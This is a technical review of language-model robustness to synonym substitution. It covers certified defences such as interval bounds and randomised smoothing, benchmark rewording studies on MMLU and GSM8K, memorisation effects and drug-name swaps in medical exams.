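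An attack tries only some versions of a sentence and can miss the harmful ones. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, measured how many it misses on short film reviews. They allowed up to three swaps from PPDB, which gave at most 5,136 versions of a sentence, few enough to test every one. An ordinary classifier scored 71.3% under the HotFlip attack and 69.8% when they tested every version. One failure that HotFlip missed was a favourable review in which "provides" became "gives".

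The gap was small because there were few synonyms to choose from. When Huang and colleagues allowed three typing errors instead, a sentence could have over 1.4 million versions. A model trained to resist HotFlip scored 74.9% under that attack but only 25.8% in the exhaustive test.

Certified robustness methods try to prove that no allowed combination of substitutions changes the model's answer, instead of searching for one that does. Certified accuracy is the share of test items where the model answers correctly and the proof succeeds. It is a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

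### Interval bounds

The proofs by Jia and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues both use interval bounds. A program tracks the range of values that all versions of a sentence together could produce in the model, instead of tracking one version at a time.

Take the text "good film", where "fine" may replace "good" and "movie" may replace "film". Suppose an invented model represents each word by two numbers: "good" by (3, 2), "fine" by (2, 1), "film" by (1, 1) and "movie" by (0, 0). It adds up the first numbers and the second numbers, and its score is twice the first total minus the second. A score above zero means a positive review. The proof works as follows:

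1. Find the range for each position. The first word contributes between 2 and 3 to the first total and between 1 and 2 to the second. The second word contributes between 0 and 1 to each.
2. Add the ranges. The first total lies between 2 and 4, and the second between 1 and 3.
3. Work out the lowest possible score by combining the smallest first total with the largest second total: 2 × 2 − 3 = 1.
4. Compare it with zero. Since even the lowest score is positive, no combination of these synonyms can change the answer.

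The program did not test the four versions separately. For ten words with four options each, it would look up 40 word vectors instead of testing about a million sentences.

The drawback is that the ranges are too wide. The four versions score 5, 4, 4 and 3, so the true minimum is 3, but the proof shows only that it is at least 1. If the score were instead the first total minus the second, all four versions would score exactly 1. The lowest value from the ranges would be 2 − 3 = −1, so the proof would fail even though no synonym lowers the score. This is because the ranges allow a first total of 2 with a second total of 3, a combination no version has.

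A real network repeats such steps through many layers. When it multiplies two uncertain values, the program computes the four products of their endpoints and keeps the smallest and largest. The excess width grows from layer to layer. Huang and colleagues reduce it by sending each single swap through the first layer separately before forming any ranges.

The more effective remedy is to train the model for the proof. Jia and colleagues minimise a mixture of two losses:

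(1 − κ) · (loss on the original text) + κ · (upper bound on the loss over all versions)

The weight κ rises during training, and so does the size of the ranges. For a convolutional network, which reads a text in short overlapping stretches, the results on 1,000 IMDB reviews were:

| Training | Accuracy under the genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Four random synonym versions added per review | 35.2% | 0.3% |
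| Interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The last network's worst-case accuracy must lie between 74.2% and 75.0%. The worst-case accuracy of the network trained on random versions could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%, because the ranges used in the proof are too wide to show much about a network that wasn't trained for them.

The best certified accuracy on SNLI was 72.7%, with words swapped only in the hypothesis. Training on random synonym substitutions was nearly as effective against the attack as certified training, with 70.8% accuracy compared with 75.0%, because a short hypothesis has far fewer possible versions than a review, but it still gave almost no guarantee of robustness.

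Interval training lowered accuracy on unaltered text from 89% to 81% on IMDB and from 83% to 79% on SNLI. Once a model was trained, however, certifying 1,000 reviews took only 5 seconds, while the genetic attack took over three hours.

Interval bounds do not extend to larger models. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that they gave no usable result on BERT, because the ranges become too wide as the number of layers grows.

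### Randomised smoothing

SAFER builds a new classifier from any existing one, using only the labels the existing one outputs. It makes many random versions of each text, replacing every word with one drawn from a list of its neighbours. The existing classifier labels each version, and the new classifier returns the most common label.

The vote is hard to overturn because synonyms have similar lists. Suppose an attacker replaces "good" with "fine". If the two words share 95 of the 100 words on their lists, the random versions of the altered text are mostly ones that the original could have produced too. Let q be the smallest share that a word's list has in common with the list of any of its synonyms. If the attacker may replace every word, the share of votes for any label can change by at most:

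Q = 1 − q₁ · q₂ · … · q_L

The answer is certain if the winning label leads the runner-up by more than 2Q. For two replaceable words with overlaps of 0.95 and 0.90, Q is 1 − 0.855 = 0.145, so the lead must be more than 29 percentage points. A vote of 80% to 20% has a lead of 60 points, which is enough. With ten words at 0.90 each, Q is about 0.65 and the lead would have to be more than 130 points, which is impossible, so long texts need lists that are almost identical.

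Ye and colleagues build the lists from chains of synonyms. If one word is a synonym of a second and the second of a third, all three belong to the same group, and each word's list contains up to 100 of the nearest members of its group. In a group of 100 or fewer, every word has the same list, so swapping one member for another does not change the vote.

The length of the lists sets the balance between accuracy and proof. These are the results for a convolutional network on IMDB:

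| Longest list | Accuracy on original texts | Certified accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 words | 88.47% | 65.58% |
| 100 words | 88.09% | 81.16% |
| 250 words | 84.83% | 79.98% |
| 1,000 words | 67.54% | 65.13% |

In the same comparison, the interval methods of Jia and colleagues and Huang and colleagues certified 79.74% and 78.74%. On Amazon reviews, SAFER certified only 24.92%, but the interval methods certified even fewer, at 14.00% and 12.36%. With BERT as the classifier, SAFER certified 87.35% of the IMDB reviews, whereas TextFooler had cut an ordinary BERT's accuracy from 91% to 20.1%.

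The guarantee is statistical because the program estimates the vote from a sample. Ye and colleagues, for example, allow a 1% risk of certifying a text wrongly. The guarantee also applies only to the voting system, not to BERT itself, so anyone who wants the protection must run BERT on many versions of every text.

Certified accuracies from different papers are hard to compare because each depends on the synonym lists and training. The 2022 study with the failed BERT test certified 76.45% of IMDB reviews with its own method and reported a lead of about 7 points over the next best. That would put all the other methods it compared near or below 70%, including some whose original papers reported much higher figures.

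### A proof about a list

All these proofs cover only the synonyms that someone supplied. A certified model may still fail if a writer uses a synonym that is missing from the list, adds a word or rearranges the sentence. In the 50,000-word vocabulary that Jia and colleagues used, 24,389 words had no listed neighbour, so the proof treated them as fixed.

False synonyms are worse than missing ones. Jia and colleagues and Ye and colleagues both took synonyms from counter-fitted vectors, which also produced TextFooler's replacement of "dullest" with "neatest". If a list contains that pair, certifying "the dullest film of the year" as negative means proving that the model will also classify "the neatest film of the year" as negative. The proof is mathematically correct, but it guarantees that the model misclassifies the second phrase.

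Chains of synonyms magnify such errors. Jia and colleagues considered merging all words connected by a chain of neighbours, which would have made a model robust automatically, but found that this would put 19,122 words in a single group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". SAFER's lists also follow chains, although the limit of 100 nearest words keeps distant members apart. Raising the limit to 1,000 extends the lists further along the chains and lowers accuracy on the original texts to 67.54%. SAFER's training method also produced the rise in antonym failures that Chen and colleagues measured.

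### Certificates for large language models

Proofs that follow values through a model are still limited to small models. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) describe the verification of transformers, the networks behind BERT and today's language models, as "at a very early stage". They tighten the bounds on the multiplications inside these networks and test their method on small sentiment classifiers and TinyBERT, a reduced version of BERT. Their guarantee covers every word vector within a certain distance of the original, which may exclude some synonyms and include antonyms.

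Voting works with any model that answers queries, so it is the usual choice for large models. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) surveys earlier work and shows that some of these certificates concern other threats, such as text that an attacker adds to a prompt.

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applied voting to GPT-3.5's answers on texts with substituted words. A language model first reduces a text to its most important words. A program then makes 1,000 versions, each keeping some words and replacing the others with synonyms, mostly from WordNet. It groups the versions by meaning, keeps only the largest group and takes a vote among GPT-3.5's answers to those versions. This gives a certified radius, the number of words that anyone could change without altering the answer. The average radius was 3.51 words for news topics, 1.58 for film reviews and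 1.16 for GSM8K mathematics problems.

For example, suppose each version keeps 4 of 20 words and replaces the other 16. If an attacker changes one word, 20% of versions keep it. If the attacker changes two words, 37% of versions keep at least one of them, and with three words, 51% do. If there are two possible labels and the right one gets 90% of the votes, changing two words leaves it with at least 53%, still a majority. Changing three could leave it with only 39%, so the radius is 2.

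This reasoning assumes that changing a word has no effect on the versions in which the program replaces it. That assumption fails for CluCERT, because it picks from synonyms of the word it removes, so a different word can lead to a different replacement. The proof step would hold if the program chose replacements from the surrounding words alone. Wang and colleagues also multiply the percentages by a factor between 0 and 1 that represents how stable the model's answers are. A factor below 1 enlarges the radius, so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of that estimate. Finally, the radius applies to the shortened text, and a new wording could change which words the language model keeps.

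Even a sound certificate of this kind would be the wrong goal for mathematics, because the radius counts changed words whether or not the new words are synonyms. In the house-sale problem from the attack on mathematical reasoning, changing "by 150%" to "to 150%" turned a profit into a loss. A model with a certified radius of 1 on that problem would have to give the same answer to both versions, so it would get at least one of them wrong.

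## Large language models on benchmarks reworded with synonyms

Proofs about large language models are still weak, so most researchers measure their average performance. They take a benchmark, have a program reword every item and compare a model's scores on the two versions. Unlike an attack such as MSCR, this design rewords items without using the model's answers, so it estimates average-case accuracy as long as the correct answers stay the same.

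Because the model answers both versions of each item, a tester can count the correct answers it lost and gained. McNemar's test uses these counts to judge whether chance could explain the difference:

(lost − gained)² / (lost + gained)

A result above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. In the first section's example, the model lost 9 correct answers on 100 items and gained 3. This gives 36 / 12 = 3, so its drop of 6 points could be chance. With 1,000 items and the same proportions, the result is 3,600 / 120 = 30. On a benchmark with many thousands of questions, even a drop of one point can be significant, but the test cannot show what caused it.

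### Dictionaries and language models as sources of synonyms

Some testers still take synonyms from dictionaries. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) describes a program that takes a synonym from a word's first WordNet synset, discards rare candidates and adjusts the ending to fit the sentence. The program correctly changes "largest" to "biggest", but it also changes "Who won the game?" to "Who prevailed the game?" This error is easy to fix, because anyone can find the entry that caused it, delete it and rerun the test.

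Replacing words with WordNet synonyms worsens a model's predictions less than replacing them with random words. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced 30% of the words in Wikipedia text and measured how well GPT-2, a model from 2019, predicted the result. Its average prediction error rose from 3.92 to 5.43 with WordNet synonyms and to 7.38 with random words. Grammar may explain part of the gap, since a random word often has the wrong part of speech.

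Other testers have a language model write the synonyms. *perturber* (2026), a service that rewords texts for tests, uses one for its vocabulary changes. A language model processes the whole sentence, so it can choose the right sense of a word and keep the grammar correct. But it doesn't follow a fixed rule, so it may replace the same word differently in two items. Testers often use a language model to check the meaning too. For the examples of changed answers that *perturber* lists, Llama-3.3-70B judged whether the two versions were equivalent.

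### Twenty-three models on three benchmarks

Llama-3.3-70B also wrote the synonyms for Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*. They had it return a list of the words it had replaced, which makes the swaps in each item easier to inspect. They tested 23 models on three benchmarks:

- MMLU, with 15,858 multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects
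- SQuAD, from which they took 1,000 questions, each answered by a phrase in a Wikipedia passage
- AMEGA, with 135 open questions about 20 medical cases, where a language model scores the responses against clinical guidelines, up to 50 points per case

Each item had a lexical version, with synonyms, and a syntactic version, with the same words in a different structure. For the syntactic version, a program found sentences that could be rearranged, for example from active to passive, and Llama rearranged them. All the tested models ran at temperature 0.

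| Benchmark | Average loss, lexical | Average loss, syntactic | Kendall's tau, lexical | Kendall's tau, syntactic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MMLU (accuracy) | 7.72 | 1.64 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| SQuAD (F1, word overlap with the answer) | 3.38 | 2.72 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| AMEGA (points out of 50) | 1.25 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

On MMLU, 22 of the 23 models lost accuracy on the lexical version, and each loss was statistically significant (McNemar's test, p < 0.001). The exception was the smallest model, which had scored below chance on the original version.

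Kendall's tau measures agreement between two rankings as the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. Twenty-three models form 253 pairs, so a tau of 0.98 means that two or three pairs swapped, and 0.89 means that about 14 did. The largest average loss went with one of the most stable rankings, which is possible because the order stays the same if every model loses about the same amount.

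Kostić and colleagues conclude that leaderboards for complex tasks are brittle. On AMEGA, however, seven of the models originally scored between 36.0 and 37.7, so a change of about a point was enough to reorder them. Rescoring by the language model might have reordered some of them even without rewording. On MMLU, any two models almost always ranked in the same order on both versions.

### When the rewording removes the term

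The large loss on MMLU is hard to interpret because the rewording changed the answer options as well as the questions. Kostić and colleagues print one question about which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The correct option is "Hierarchy of needs", the name of Maslow's theory. The lexical version changes it to "Ladder of necessities" and changes two of the wrong options, "Expectancy-value" and "Goal-setting", to "Anticipation-benefit" and "Objective-establishing".

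Llama was instructed to preserve technical terms but failed to do so here. A reader can still guess the answer, since "ladder" suggests an order and "necessities" suggests survival. But the item now tests whether someone can decode a made-up name rather than whether they know the name of a theory. A model that gets only the reworded item wrong may still understand ordinary synonyms.

The results on SQuAD suggest that rewording the answers matters. Llama had to leave the answer phrase in each SQuAD passage unchanged, and synonyms lowered F1 only slightly more than rearrangement did, by 3.38 points compared with 2.72. By exact match, a stricter score, the average drops were about 4.2 and 2.7 points. On MMLU, where the options changed too, synonyms lowered scores almost five times as much as rearrangement did. The tasks differ in other ways, so the comparison isn't conclusive. Rewording only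 the questions in one version and only the options in another would show where the loss comes from.

The same problem weakens the conclusion that models depend more on vocabulary than on grammar. In the printed example, the lexical version changes words throughout the question and all four options, while the syntactic version leaves the options unchanged. A fair comparison would need similar amounts of change in both versions.

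Kostić and colleagues report no human check of the reworded items and no human baseline, which could largely explain why the models lost points. For a baseline, one group of experts would answer the original items and a comparable group would answer the reworded ones. They would have to be experts because a layperson cannot tell that "Anticipation-benefit" stands for expectancy-value theory. If the experts lost as many points as the models, the rewording would have damaged the items, but if they lost none, the models would have failed to follow the meaning. Four hundred items per group would give a margin of error of about 5 points, enough to tell a loss of 9 points from no loss.

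### Why stronger models lose more points

Larger models lost more on MMLU. The correlation between the logarithm of a model's size and its loss was 0.84, and Kostić and colleagues take this as evidence that scale doesn't bring robustness. But a weak model has little to lose. Someone who guesses on a question with four options scores 25%, with or without synonyms, so the loss has to come out of whatever a model scores above that:

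| Model | Original MMLU accuracy | Loss in points | Loss as a share of accuracy above 25% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 86.1% | 9.7 | 16% |
| Qwen3-235B | 85.5% | 9.4 | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.9% | 8.8 | 15% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.4% | 9.3 | 17% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.0% | 9.3 | 17% |
| GPT-5-nano | 69.6% | 10.2 | 23% |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.0% | 9.7 | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.8% | 8.1 | 21% |
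| Gemma-3-4b | 57.2% | 5.7 | 18% |
| Gemma-3-1b | 38.8% | 2.7 | 20% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25.7% | 0.9 | – |

By this measure the strongest models were among the most robust. The correlation also depends heavily on the smallest models. Among the open models with 20 billion parameters or more, losses ranged only from 8.4 to 9.7 points and did not grow steadily with size. (Llama-3.3-70B gained no visible advantage from having written the synonyms, since it lost as much as GPT-5-mini, which had almost the same original score.)

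Items damaged by the rewording would produce much the same pattern. Suppose 16% of the items became unanswerable and every model guessed on those, getting 25% right. A model with 86.1% accuracy would lose 0.16 × (86.1 − 25), or 9.8 points, almost exactly what GPT-OSS-120b lost. Gemma-3-4b would lose 5.2 points, a little less than its actual 5.7. Damage on that scale could explain everything the best models lost, but GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-4B each lost about 3 points more than this calculation predicts.

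In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with many rewordings per problem. They gave eight open models 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, with an average of about 20 versions per problem that varied in names, tone and structure as well as vocabulary. Besides worst-case accuracy, they measured best-case accuracy, which counts a problem as solved if the model solves at least one version. The average gap between the two was 74.7 points. Phi-4 solved 93.4% of GSM8K problems in their original wording, but its worst-case accuracy was 38.2% and its best-case accuracy was 99.2%.

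Thakur and colleagues report that strong models lose more correct answers than they gain, while weak ones often gain more. The losses minus the gains correlated with original accuracy at 0.98. Simple arithmetic produces such a correlation even if all models are equally sensitive. If every model loses a fraction α of its correct answers and recovers a fraction β of its wrong ones, then for an original accuracy A:

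losses − gains = αA − β(1 − A) = (α + β)A − β

The weaker models often lost a larger share of the problems they had originally solved. On GSM8K, GPT-OSS-20B failed at least one version of 60% of those problems, and Mistral-7B did so for 94%.

The rewording may have caused some of these failures too. One version that Phi-4 got wrong replaces the original problem text with a series of questions about the thickness of four books, and the part that Thakur and colleagues print contains no measurements. Phi-4 answered that it had too little information, which would be correct if the rest of the version contained no measurements either. Replacing the models that wrote, checked and scored the versions lowered the average share of problems lost from 45.9% to as little as 34.0%, but the ranking of the tested models hardly changed. Thakur and colleagues did not measure how often people agreed with the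 checks.

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* that a model becomes robust on a task as it masters it, which is almost the opposite of the claim that bigger models aren't more robust. They tested nine models on 100 examples from each of six datasets, under 24 conditions that included paraphrases, formatting changes and different temperatures. An example counted as robust only if the model's output was equivalent under all 24. Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in this measure.

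High accuracy forces some consistency, since a model that is nearly always right must nearly always give the same answer. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues calculated how consistent the models would be if errors in each condition were independent. For film reviews, the predicted consistency was 33% to 54%, and the models reached 81% to 94%. But a review that is confusing in one form is usually confusing in others, so errors are not independent and any real model should beat that baseline. Accuracy also doesn't explain some large differences in consistency. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, two models whose accuracy differed by one point were consistent on 78% and 56% of the examples.

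### Steady averages, unsteady answers

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) also counted how many individual answers changed, because gains and losses cancel in an average. They tested 13 models on factual questions and mathematics problems. GPT-4.1-mini wrote several paraphrases of each question, and two automatic checks removed those whose meaning had changed. People then judged about 1,250 of the remaining question pairs and agreed that 92% to 98%, depending on the dataset, had exactly the same meaning.

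Average accuracy typically changed by 0 to 5 points. On GSM8K, GPT-4.1 fell from 94.0% on the original wording to 89.7% on average across all wordings. It scored 93.6% when the researchers took its most common answer to each question, so most of its errors were on questions it usually answered correctly in other wordings. Faulty paraphrases would produce the same pattern. If as many as 8% of the GSM8K paraphrases had changed the question, the bound from label error described earlier would allow for no true loss in accuracy.

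Faghih and colleagues also report that paraphrasing changed the correctness label of up to 23% of questions. On factual questions they counted "not attempted" as a third label, so a change was not always a switch between right and wrong. GPT-3.5's label changed on 21.8% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. It got 9.1% right in the original wording and 6.8% by majority, so at most 15.9% can have switched between right and wrong. The rest must have switched between a wrong answer and no answer.

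Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) tested more models on far more questions in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*. They used GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of each of almost 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, and had 34 models answer every version. They left the answer options unchanged, so the problem with Maslow's theory could not arise. On average, a model changed its answer at least once across the six wordings for 15–30% of the questions.

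Rankings also changed little here, with a tau above 0.9 on every benchmark. On MMLU, 28 models scored lower on the paraphrases, five stayed about the same and one improved. These counts don't show how large the changes were, and they may overstate the robustness of the five stable models. Six of the 34 models had almost identical scores near 25% on every benchmark, as they would if they always chose the same option, and rewording the question cannot lower the score of a model that does this.

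Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones were less consistent (a correlation of −0.51), while among larger models the more accurate ones were more consistent (0.79). This is because a model that ignores the question gives the same answer however the question is worded, so it can be perfectly consistent without being accurate.

Lunardi and colleagues did not have people check the paraphrases, which they leave to future work. As evidence that the paraphrases are good, they point out that models gave more distinct answers as the number of paraphrases grew. But adding a paraphrase can never reduce the number of distinct answers, so bad paraphrases would produce the same trend. They also report that the first and fifth paraphrases gave the same average accuracy of 0.54. This shows that neither was worse than the other, but both could still be slightly worse than the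 original.

*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) reports that synonym swaps that preserved the meaning of medical prompts often had little effect on accuracy. This smaller result is consistent with the steady averages.

### Answers without a fixed key

Benchmarks with one correct answer per question may miss changes in the quality of longer responses. In *Are Large Language Models Really Robust to Word-Level Perturbations?*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) therefore used 1,000 open-ended questions and scored the answers with a reward model, a network trained to predict which responses people prefer. They altered 10%, 20% or 33% of each question by misspelling words, swapping their order or substituting synonyms.

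The study is best known for the finding that fine-tuning makes models less robust. The preprint of 2023 gives separate figures for synonyms, which support this in only one of two model families. With a third of each question altered, the scores were:

| Model | Stage of training | Original score | With synonyms | Relative drop |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-7B | pretrained | 22.6 | 22.0 | 2.65% |
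| Alpaca-7B | trained on instructions | 37.2 | 35.2 | 5.38% |
| Beaver-7B | also trained on human preferences | 43.2 | 40.3 | 6.71% |
| Llama-2-7B | pretrained | 50.2 | 48.5 | 3.39% |
| Llama-2-chat-7B | fine-tuned for conversation | 60.8 | 59.3 | 2.47% |
| Llama-2-chat-13B | fine-tuned for conversation | 62.5 | 60.9 | 2.56% |
| Llama-2-chat-70B | fine-tuned for conversation | 63.6 | 61.9 | 2.67% |

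In the Llama 2 family, the fine-tuned models lost slightly less of their score than the pretrained one when questions were reworded with synonyms. The overall averages show the reverse because they include misspellings, which lowered scores far more. Beaver lost 34% of its score when a third of the question was misspelled.

Even the small synonym effects are doubtful, because many of the "synonyms" may not be synonyms. In the example that Wang and colleagues print, the program changes "the meaning of veronica" to "the meaning that veronica" and then to "the meaning : veronica". The reward model also scores the altered question and the answer together, so it may lower the score because the question is oddly worded. For "the meaning that veronica", Beaver still answered that Veronica is a female name of Latin origin meaning "true image", though more briefly than before, and the score fell from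 42.3 to 31.9.

### Names, number formats and parts of a prompt

Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, made even smaller changes than synonym swaps. They took 677 GSM8K problems and either gave the characters new names or rewrote numbers, as in "$5" to "5 dollars". These are the shares of problems that each model solved in the original wording and failed in the new one:

| Model | All changes | New names | New number formats |
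|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral-7B | 45.1% | 27.3% | 63.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.5% | 23.5% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 18.2% | 39.6% |

These figures are shares of all the problems, so the flip rates would be higher. They also leave out the gains, so they don't measure the drop in accuracy.

The figures are also hard to reconcile with other studies. Mistral-7B must have originally solved at least 63.1% of the problems with new number formats to lose that many, but Thakur and colleagues measured its accuracy on GSM8K at 48.4%. Faghih and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B answered 84.8% of all GSM8K wordings correctly, so full paraphrases made it fail far less often than changing "$5" to "5 dollars" apparently did. The studies used different prompts, problems and model versions, which may explain the discrepancies. The scoring program may also have failed to recognise correct answers written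 in the new format.

Han and colleagues also took 60 failures per model and copied internal values, one layer at a time, from the run on the original problem into the run on the altered one. This restored the correct answer in 43 cases for Llama-3-8B, three for Mistral-7B and none for Qwen2.5-7B, so a repair that works for one model may do nothing for another. Their best repair fixed 12.2% of Llama's failures.

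In an ordinary prompt, some words matter more than others. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?*, divided prompts into five parts and altered one part at a time. For the synonym test they used NLTK, through which many programs access WordNet. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, answered medical questions, translated, rated passwords and wrote code. The table gives the share of outputs that failed:

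| Altered part of the prompt | Synonyms substituted | Part deleted |
|---|---:|---:|
| Directive (the task itself) | 59.7% | 84.7% |
| Additional information | 55.2% | 61.8% |
| Output format | 53.6% | 54.6% |
| Examples | 53.2% | 54.8% |
| Role ("You are a medical expert") | 51.8% | 53.4% |
| Control | 54.7% | 61.4% |

These figures, which Zheng and colleagues call attack success rates, count all wrong outputs, including errors the model would have made anyway. In the synonym test, the rate was 54.7% for the control, in which no meaningful part of the prompt changed. Synonyms in the directive therefore added about 5 percentage points, and synonyms elsewhere added almost nothing. It makes sense that the directive matters most, because misunderstanding "summarise" leads to failure however clear the rest of the prompt is.

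The headline rates are higher because a filter kept only the 20% of altered prompts whose wording had become least probable under a language model, which favours bad synonyms. The filter raised the directive's rate to 65.0% and the control's to 61.2%, and the difference between them shrank.

### Memorised wording

Many benchmark questions are on the internet, and a model trained on them may recall the answers from the wording. Researchers call this presence of test questions in training data contamination. If a model relies on such recall, its accuracy would fall on reworded questions even if it understood every synonym. Poor understanding would also lower accuracy, so the drop alone is not enough to identify the cause.

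Older benchmarks have had more time to enter training data, so comparing benchmarks by age is a rough way to test whether models do better on the original wording because they saw it in training. Lunardi and colleagues found that slightly more models did better with the original wording on older benchmarks, but the correlation was only −0.33. With six benchmarks, it would have to be stronger than about −0.81 to be statistically significant.

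Comparing subjects gives somewhat better evidence. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that rewording reduced accuracy most in the subjects with the most contamination, with the largest drops in computer science and law. Five of the six models could also reproduce questions and answer options exactly or almost exactly. The sixth, DeepSeek-R1, could reconstruct parts of many questions but none exactly, and rewording hardly affected its accuracy. Memorised wording would explain this pattern, but so would rewording that damaged technical terms, since law and computer science have many fixed expressions with no exact synonym.

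Testers can also test directly for memorization. *From Small to Large* (2026) gives a model only the answer options of a medical question and prompts it to reconstruct the question. A model that produces the same patient and symptoms has probably seen the question before. However, distinctive options can give the question away, and a model that fails to reconstruct it may still have seen it. The method cannot work when every question has the options yes, no and maybe.

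A model that has memorised a test question doesn't necessarily use that memory to answer it. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes earlier work in which models memorised test items but did not score higher as a result. It also cites evidence that training on paraphrased test items raises scores, so a reworded benchmark may still reward memory. A model that has seen a question discussed in many forms could be both contaminated and robust to rewording. This possibility weakens Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' inference that contamination was low because models seldom did well on the original wording alone.

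Some of Kostić and colleagues' results are evidence against memorised wording as the main cause of the models' losses on MMLU. Rearranging a sentence also breaks a memorised string of words, yet it lowered scores by only 1.64 points, though the unchanged answer options may still have helped a model remember. The ranking of models on MMLU also barely changed after the rewording. Kostić and colleagues suggest that a top model might simply be the one most overfitted to a benchmark's language, but in that case the top models should have fallen in the ranking. Memorisation could explain both the losses and the stable ranking only if all the models had memorised the questions to a similar degree.

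For a cleaner test, researchers could write new questions that match the old ones in subject and difficulty, reword both sets with the same program and have experts check the results. If models lost accuracy only on the old questions, memory would be the likely cause. If they lost as much on the new ones, they would be reacting to the wording itself. The 368 unpublished NLI items described earlier show that writing such a set is feasible, although researchers used them to study shortcuts, not synonyms.

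### The newest models tested

Nearly all these figures come from models released in 2025 or earlier. The newest models Kostić and colleagues tested include GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the July 2025 Qwen3 models, and they tested only the two smaller versions in the GPT-5 family. The newest models Faghih and colleagues tested were GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3, although their study appeared in July 2026.

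Results for models from the second half of 2026 are hard to find. *Intelligent Multimodal Retrieval and Reasoning for Geospatial Knowledge Discovery* (2026), which appeared in June, tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and the older GPT-4o on about 100 paraphrased questions for a geographic research platform. GPT-5.5 scored 77 for correctness, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 74, GPT-4o 68 and the platform's own search system 66. The researchers note that paraphrasing changed the ranking. These scores cover only the paraphrases, so they do not show how much the rewording reduced each model's accuracy. Claude Opus 4.7 also wrote the paraphrases, which the researchers warn may have given it an advantage.

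## Drug names and other specialist synonyms

Specialist databases list exact synonyms for drug names. Advil is a brand name for ibuprofen, so a medical question about one is nearly always a question about the other. "Ibuprofen" also has only one sense. Swapping drug names therefore mostly avoids the two main faults of general synonym lists, which are sense mismatches and loose synonyms. Loose synonyms damage a question when a program rewords a term that has no exact synonym, such as "hierarchy of needs".

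Brand and generic drug names are both in everyday use. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) audited the mental health treatments that language models recommend. Among responses that named the antidepressant sertraline, 16.5% of those to clinicians and 35.3% of those to patients used its brand name, Zoloft.

The label can still be wrong after a swap in a few predictable cases. Some products combine two drugs, so the brand name of one ingredient cannot stand for the whole product. A brand name can also mean different drugs in different countries. For example, Flomax is a prostate medicine in the United States and an anti-inflammatory in Italy. Some questions are about the name itself, such as "What is the generic name of Advil?", and make no sense after the swap.

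In natural language inference (NLI), the direction of the swap matters too, because a brand name is more specific than a generic one. "She took Advil" entails "She took ibuprofen", but the reverse doesn't hold, since she could have taken another brand of ibuprofen. A swap that is harmless in a medical exam question can therefore turn an entailment into a neutral pair.

### How physicians checked the pairs

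In *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) present RABBITS, a test that swaps drug names in medical exam questions. They started from RxNorm, a database of drug names kept by the US National Library of Medicine, and used its "ingredient of" and "tradename of" relations to find 2,271 generic names and 6,961 brand names.

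Even this curated list needed a lot of cleaning. Some brand names, such as "today" and "perform", are ordinary words, and removing names like these left 581 generic and 4,297 brand names. A program then made trial swaps in the exam questions, and two physicians looked for mistakes. They found these problems:

- The program replaced one half of a combination, turning "trimethoprim/sulfamethoxazole" into "proloprim/sulfamethoxazole".
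- Some brands were for animals.
- Some brands did not fit the treatment described, such as the brand name of a cream for a drug given into a vein.
- Some drugs are also natural substances in the body or in food, such as insulin, calcium and caffeine. A question about a patient's insulin level is not about a product.

GPT-4o then helped remove brands that were mainly for animals or whose main ingredient was a different drug. A second language model suggested brand names for each remaining generic name, and a physician chose one, which produced 525 pairs. The program repeated the swaps with these pairs, and the two physicians removed any question that had become ambiguous or inconsistent.

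The final test uses 378 questions from MedQA and 348 from MedMCQA, two sets of multiple-choice medical exam questions. The program made 1,442 swaps from generic to brand name but only 29 in the other direction, because exam writers overwhelmingly use generic names. Gallifant and colleagues therefore report scores only for generic-to-brand swaps. They kept the altered questions private to keep them out of training data.

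### How much the brand names cost

The 23 models lost about 4 percentage points on average. The table shows some of these models, with accuracy averaged over the two exams. Its last column corrects for guessing as in the previous section, since these questions also have four options.

| Model | Generic names | Brand names | Loss in points | Loss as a share of accuracy above 25% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
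| GPT-4 | 92.00% | 89.37% | 2.63 | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 90.36% | 87.42% | 2.94 | 4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.10% | 81.61% | 4.49 | 7% |
| Llama-3-70B | 76.64% | 69.71% | 6.93 | 13% |
| Qwen2-72B | 76.64% | 72.81% | 3.83 | 7% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 70.92% | 64.62% | 6.29 | 14% |
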